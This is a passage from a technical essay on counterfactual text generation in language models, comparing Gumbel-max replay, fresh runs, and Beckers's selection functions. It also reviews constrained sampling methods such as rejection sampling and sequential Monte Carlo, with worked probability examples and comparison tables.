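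The formula also suggests that, in a language model, the dispute matters more when the observed token was unlikely. If the token had probability 0.95 and has 0.9 after the change, it persists with a probability between about 0.89 and 0.95 whatever the sampler, which is close to the 0.9 that a fresh run gives. If the observed token had a probability of only 0.1, any token with a new probability between 0.1 and 0.9 can have a counterfactual probability anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the sampler. These uncertainties accumulate over a long text, and the bounds on a whole continuation may be too wide to be useful.

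Stability narrows the bounds less than its prominence suggests. Lally and colleagues measured the average width of the bounds in five simulated tasks, including crossing a grid and treating sepsis. Stability for the observed outcome reduced the width by less than 3%, and stability and monotonicity together reduced it by 1% to 18%. Imposing stability for every outcome would narrow the bounds further, as the three-outcome example shows. Still, much of a Gumbel-max answer's precision evidently comes from the Gumbel noise and not from stability.

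Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to choose actions that do well in the worst case. Their worst-case results beat those of Gumbel-max in all five tasks, though Gumbel-max did better on average on one path in the sepsis task. In a separate test of average rewards in a grid task, both methods were consistent with the true value, so the choice of causal model matters mainly for individual histories.

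All of this assumes we know the probabilities, but customers of a closed model often have only estimates from repeated runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the bounds to this case. For a Gumbel-max sampler, it gets a lower limit for an outcome by setting that outcome's probability to the bottom of its estimated range and every other outcome's to the top of its own.

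### What would settle the choice

If the goal is to estimate an average difference between two models or two prompts, keeping the alternative close to the original does no harm, and the tester should choose a sampler by its variance. The tester can try several samplers on a small set of prompts and keep the one that gives the most precise estimate. For a ranking by win rates, the tester must also decide whether the result should describe independent answers, as users get them, and how much a tie should count.

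To test a claim about one past text, one can replay the noise if the operator stored it, whether or not the sampler is stable. Without a record, it makes sense to calculate the bounds and check whether the conclusion holds across the whole range. In the example with three outcomes, both Gumbel-max and the simple semantics make outcome 2 the more likely replacement, but some stable samplers never choose it. Anyone who claims that outcome 2 would probably have occurred is therefore relying on an assumption and should state it. Knowing that the outcomes have a natural order can justify a narrower range.

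Fresh runs are better for explaining what a prompt tends to produce, provided one also reruns the original prompt to see how often its output changes without any edit. They also suit tests of a model's claims about its own behavior. Beckers proposes the simple semantics as the baseline for such tests because even the model has access to it. A model predicting its answer to a different prompt normally has no access to the sampler's noise, so it would be unfair to mark the prediction wrong for not matching one particular replay.

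## One framework for alternatives with different properties

How close an alternative should be to the original output depends on its purpose. Beckers proposes using one causal model of text generation for all purposes and varying only the selection function, a rule that determines which alternative outputs are allowed, given what the model produced and what has changed. To compute the counterfactual distribution, one takes the model's ordinary probabilities for the changed prompt, sets those of the excluded outputs to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one.

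### Three selection functions

Suppose a variable took the value $y$ when its causes had the values $a$, and the change gives the causes the values $a^*$. If $S$ is the admitted set, the counterfactual probability of an admitted value $y^*$ is

$$P_S(y^*\mid a^*)=\frac{P(y^*\mid a^*)}{\sum_{y'\in S}P(y'\mid a^*)}.$$

The admitted set must always contain the observed value. If the causes haven't changed, it must contain only that value, so that supposing no change gives back the original output. Philosophers call this kind of conditioning Bayesianized imaging, and Beckers wants to explore the connection in later work.

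He defines three selection functions:

- The unrestricted function admits every value. For a language model with a changed prompt, this is the simple semantics.
- The stable function admits the observed value and every value whose probability grew by a larger factor than the observed value's.
- The explanatory function is for counterfactual explanations. It admits outputs that are far from the original, relative to the size of the prompt change, and at least as probable under the new prompt as the original output was under the old one.

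In symbols, the explanatory function admits $y'$ if

$$\frac{d(y',y)}{d(x^*,x)}\ge\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad P(y'\mid x^*)\ge P(y\mid x),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ a threshold above 1. The user chooses both to suit the task.

An invented example shows how the functions differ. A bank's chatbot can reject a loan request, refer it to a colleague or approve it, and in the actual run it rejected the request. Someone then changes one word of the prompt, which counts as a change of size 1. The distance from a rejection is 1 for a referral and 3 for an approval, and the threshold is 2.

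| Answer | Old prompt | New prompt, unrestricted | New prompt, stable | New prompt, explanatory | Replay with Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Refer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.42 |

The probability of a rejection fell to 60% of its old value and the probability of a referral fell to 50% of its old value, so the stable function excludes the referral. The explanatory function allows only the approval, because it is far enough from a rejection and its probability of 0.55 is higher than the rejection's old probability of 0.50.

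Replay rules out the referral too, but it divides the probability between the other two answers differently. No selection function can reproduce that division, because the answers a set admits keep the same proportions as in a fresh run, here 0.30 to 0.55. Beckers's framework therefore includes stability as a property but not replay as a method. He considers this an advantage, because the Gumbel-max sampler favors some outcomes in ways that stability doesn't require.

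### What the stable function does to averages

Beckers illustrates the gap between the unrestricted and stable functions with a variable that has 1,000 equally probable values, whatever value its cause takes. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 in this way and has picked 1. With a different prompt, the unrestricted function gives every number a probability of 1/1000. The stable function makes it certain that the model would have picked 1 again, because no other number's probability grew by a larger factor. This looks like a success for the stable function, since a change that doesn't affect the probabilities doesn't change the output, as in replay.

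A tiny change in the probabilities undoes this success. (This calculation and the others about the stable function below are not in Beckers's paper.) Suppose the new prompt raises the probabilities of 500 numbers by 0.1% and lowers the rest by 0.1%, and the number 1 is among those lowered. The stable function now allows the number 1 and all 500 numbers whose probabilities rose. The probability that the model would have picked 1 again falls from certainty to about 1/501, whereas Gumbel-max still keeps the number 99.9% of the time. The stable function's result depends on whether another value gained more, but not on how much more.

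Real edits to a prompt usually shift the probability of almost every token slightly, so the case with the tiny change is the realistic one. After a trivial edit, a fresh run reproduces the earlier answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, about once in 38,000 attempts. If tokens that gained slightly more than the observed one hold half of the remaining probability at each step, the stable function reproduces it about once in 220. Replay would nearly always reproduce it, provided the shifts are small enough. The stable function therefore brings alternatives closer to the original than a fresh run does, but far less than one might expect from a rule designed to keep them close.

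The stable function also lacks marginal preservation, meaning that its counterfactuals, averaged over all original outputs, don't match the model's ordinary distribution for the changed prompt. An estimate built from them can therefore differ from one obtained by running the model on the changed prompt.

The disagreement appears in an example with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 when the prompt changes. If A was observed, the stable function allows only A, so A has probability 1. If B was observed, the function allows both tokens, so A has its ordinary probability of 0.7. Suppose an auditor has the logs of 1,000 runs, 600 with A and 400 with B, and wants to know how many would have given A with the changed prompt.

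| Method | From the 600 runs with A | From the 400 runs with B | Total with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Replay with Gumbel-max | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Stable function | 600 | 280 | 880 |

If the auditor simply sent the changed prompt 1,000 times, about 700 answers would be A. The stable function therefore overstates A's share by 18 percentage points.

This also happens beyond the example. If one outcome gained more than all the others, it belongs to every stable set. Excluding other outcomes can only raise its probability, and it becomes certain in the runs that originally produced it. Its average probability is therefore too high as long as any other outcome is still possible.

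A sampler with the right probabilities could give A a counterfactual probability of 1 after an observed A, and another could give it 0.7 after an observed B. No such sampler could do both, because runs with an observed A already contribute 0.6 of A's new total probability of 0.7, leaving only 0.1 for runs with an observed B. This weakens Beckers's complaint that Gumbel-max adds unmotivated constraints to stability. With only two tokens, the only constraint it adds is marginal preservation, which alone reduces A's probability after an observed B from 0.7 to 0.25.

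Beckers can reply that closeness is part of the question, so the question concerns only the admitted outputs. Answers to it need not average out to the ordinary distribution, so the figure of 880 is not a contradiction. But it does make the stable function unsuitable for estimating the average effect of a prompt change.

### Gaps in the explanatory function

Beckers proposes the explanatory function and intends to implement it, but reports no experiments with it. The function combines validity and minimality in one ratio, so a larger edit counts only if it leads to a more distant output. As written, it doesn't satisfy his definition of a selection function, which requires every admitted set to contain the observed output. The function always excludes that output because its distance from itself is zero.

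The simplest repair is to require the observed value only when nothing has changed, which is all that consistency needs. The bear and lion example also supports this repair. To carry the agent's caution over to the lion, we would admit only the cautious options, 1 and 3. But Beckers's definition requires us to admit the observed option 2 as well, even though it now means facing the lion. All three options are then admitted, so the result is a fresh run.

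The explanatory function may also admit no alternatives. If the new prompt had given the approval a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.55, the approval would have been excluded for falling below the rejection's original 0.50. The referral is already excluded because it is too close to a rejection, so the admitted set would be empty and the formula would divide by zero. One could take an empty set to mean that the edit doesn't explain the rejection, but that seems strict for an edit that doubled the chance of an approval.

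Rescaling also removes the most useful number, the total ordinary probability of the admitted outputs, which is the sum in the formula's denominator. The explanatory function gives the approval a counterfactual probability of 1 whether a fresh run approves the loan 55% or 95% of the time. Yet Beckers elsewhere judges an explanation by whether it makes a distant output sufficiently probable, and this sum is that probability. Anyone who uses the function should report it, since it shows which of two edits explains the rejection better.

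Both conditions need adjusting for long texts. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a particular answer of 50 tokens is about $10^{15}$ times as probable as a particular answer of 100 tokens. The condition on probability would therefore admit short answers and exclude long ones, regardless of content. The condition on distance is too easy to meet if $d$ counts changed words. After a one-word edit to the prompt, almost any newly sampled 200-word story passes because it differs from the original by more than two words. Scoring each output for one property, as Goethals and colleagues do with sentiment and toxicity, would help with both problems. We could then compare the probabilities of negative and positive stories rather than of individual texts.

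Beckers mentions that a search over similar prompts could also be used to help the user rather than to explain an output. Someone who asks whether the King of France is bald should get no confident answer, because France has no king. If a slightly different prompt concentrates the probability on a few similar answers, the system could ask whether the user meant the president. This search needs only the ordinary distributions for the two prompts, so the difficulties with the selection function don't affect it.

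### Restricting tokens or whole texts

Beckers's definition applies a selection function to each variable separately, and each token is a variable in his model of text generation. But his explanatory function compares complete outputs. This matters because restricting each token in turn can give texts different probabilities than restricting the whole text does, even when both allow the same texts.

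Suppose the first token is a or b, with equal probability, and the second is c or d. The probability of d is 0.1 after a and 0.9 after b. The second token of the original text was d, and we want an alternative that keeps it.

| Text | Ordinary probability | Restricted token by token | Restricted as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| b c | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
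| b d | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If we apply the restriction token by token, the model chooses between a and b as if there were no restriction, then has to write d. The text "a d" therefore gets half of the probability, even though the model would rarely write it without the restriction. If we instead restrict the whole text, "a d" and "b d" keep their original proportions of 1 to 9. No choice of admitted tokens at each step can produce these proportions, because a and b stay equally likely whenever both are admitted.

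The finished text is also a variable in Beckers's model, but restricting that variable doesn't help. The tokens determine the text, so once the tokens are fixed, the text has only one possible value, which the selection function either admits or rejects. We can instead treat the whole output as a single variable with the prompt as its only cause. This is also a legitimate causal model, and it gives the proportions of 1 to 9. The counterfactual therefore depends on whether we describe the same system in terms of tokens or texts. With the unrestricted function, this problem doesn't arise, because both descriptions give the distribution of a fresh run.

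Like replay, the stable function depends on positions when it is applied token by token. After a word is inserted, the token observed at each later position has usually become very improbable there. Nearly all the alternatives have then gained more than it did, so the stable function allows almost any of them.

Engineers met the same distortion when they tried to make language models write valid code or fill in forms. The usual method, locally constrained decoding, blocks every token that would immediately break a rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all strings of three binary digits are equally probable and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. Blocking tokens step by step instead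 gives 001 and 010 a probability of 1/4 each and 100 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is still 1 in half of cases, and the string must then be 100.

A language model under a constraint can also reach a point where no sensible continuation is allowed. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that may not use words of more than five letters. The model can start a sentence about the cost of a fixed-rate loan and get as far as "mortg", which it cannot sensibly complete within the limit. Without the limit, it would have written "mortgage". A method that considered the whole text would have avoided the word from the start.

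### Drawing texts from a restricted distribution

For an answer of one token, we can apply a selection function directly to the model's probabilities. For longer texts, we need to sample from the restricted distribution, and the simplest way is rejection sampling. We run the model on the changed prompt, keep the text if it is admitted, and otherwise discard it and try again. The accepted texts follow the restricted distribution exactly. In the example with a and b, half of all runs end in d, and nine tenths of those begin with b.

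Getting one admitted text takes $1/Z$ runs on average, where $Z$ is the total ordinary probability of the admitted texts (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*). That is two runs if $Z$ is 0.5 and 1,000 if it is 0.001. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of texts pass in many tasks with a strict format.

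We can use the number of discarded runs to estimate $Z$, which measures how well an edit explains an output. Lipkin and colleagues use a known formula for this when sampling single tokens, and it works equally well for whole texts. If we sample until we have accepted $L+1$ texts, rejecting $n$ along the way, then $L/(n+L)$ is an unbiased estimate of $Z$. With two accepted texts and 19 rejected ones, the estimate is 1/20. This estimate is rough, and accepting more texts would make it more precise.

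Parys and colleagues reduce the waste without changing the distribution. Their method records every beginning that it has found impossible to complete and removes its probability from later attempts. Some of their tests generated input files for finding bugs in database software. In these tests, an older method that learned only from the rejected texts themselves still had a rejection rate above 99% after 1,000 samples. The new method lowered the rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples.

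Sequential Monte Carlo gives up exactness to save more time. It develops many partial texts in parallel and moves its effort to the promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to controlling large language models by treating a restriction as evidence on which to condition the text. In the version of Loula and colleagues, each round has three steps:

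1. Extend every partial text by one token, choosing only among tokens that the rules allow.
2. Multiply the weight of each partial text by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. If the rules forced an improbable token, the weight drops sharply.
3. Draw a new set of partial texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that some disappear and others continue in several copies.

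If the example has ten partial texts, five begin with a and five with b. The restriction then forces d on all of them, which multiplies the weights by 0.1 after a and by 0.9 after b. The texts that begin with a now hold 0.5 of a total weight of 5, or 10%, which is the correct share.

Loula and colleagues tested the approach on four tasks with ten partial texts at a time. The table shows the three tasks for which they used a formal grammar. Scores are the share of correct answers, except for the molecules, where they measure how closely a molecule resembles a drug. The results in the last column also use checks, such as simulating a plan, that are too slow to apply to every possible token.

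| Task | No restriction | Step by step | Step by step, with corrected weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal descriptions of goals | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Correcting the weights improved the scores only modestly, and most of the gain on the first two tasks came with the slow checks. Someone who just wants a working query may therefore not care much about the distortion. But for a counterfactual, the probabilities are the answer, so reporting 50% instead of 10% for "a d" would be a serious error.

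*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that these methods give a biased estimate of the distribution with any finite number of partial texts, although the estimate converges to the right distribution as the number grows. Parys and colleagues object that users have no principled way to tell when they have enough partial texts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) aims at the same restricted distribution with a Markov chain, which refines a text over many steps. Parys and colleagues raise the same objection to this approach.

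Fewer partial texts are needed if the sampler can predict which beginnings will end in an admitted text. If we knew the chance of this for each beginning, we could multiply each token's probability by that chance and sample exactly. In the example, this would change the equal probabilities of a and b to 0.1 and 0.9 before the model wrote anything. Dang and colleagues estimate the chance with a small statistical model that imitates the language model. This raised a Llama model's accuracy at writing function calls in a strict format from 69.7% to 71.6% with 16 partial texts, but made generation about ten times slower than unrestricted generation. With a smaller imitation model, accuracy was 71.5% and generation was about three times slower.

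All these papers deal with rules such as grammars and required keywords, and none applies its method to Beckers's selection functions. The techniques should transfer best to restrictions that one can check early, such as keeping the first sentence of a story. It is hard to tell from the first half of a story whether it will have a happy ending, so sequential Monte Carlo would have little information to guide it until the last few sentences. Rejection sampling would work about as well for such a restriction, and it also works with closed models if the restriction concerns only the content of the text.

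The stable and explanatory functions need more access to the model because they compare probabilities. Beckers writes that customers of a closed model can estimate these counterfactuals by sampling often enough, but this is realistic only for short answers. For a long text, the customer would need a provider that reports the probability of any given text.

### Methods and their properties

The table compares the main methods for a changed prompt. A method has consistency if it reproduces the original output when the prompt is unchanged, and explanatory distance if it searches for outputs unlike the original. The replay entries assume the Gumbel-max sampler without cutoffs such as top-p, and stability in those entries applies to each token, not to the whole text.

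| Method | Consistency | Stability | Marginal preservation | Closeness | Explanatory distance | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored noise | yes | yes | yes | strong while the texts stay aligned | no | control of the sampler and a record of its noise |
| Replay of inferred noise | yes | yes | yes, if the model wrote the original with this sampler | strong while the texts stay aligned | no | the original text and all token probabilities |
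| Fresh run (unrestricted function) | by definition only; an actual new run may differ | no | yes | no | no | prompts only |
| Comparison by meaning | for the category, not the text | for categories | yes | in the chosen categories | no | many samples and a classifier |
| Stable function, token by token | yes | yes | no | weak after small shifts in many probabilities | no | token probabilities for both prompts |
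| Explanatory function, whole texts | only with a separate rule for unchanged prompts | no | no | no | yes, if it admits anything | probabilities of whole texts and a distance measure |
| Search for a prompt change, with fresh runs | as for a fresh run | no | yes, for each prompt tested | no | yes, in the scored property | many runs and a classifier |
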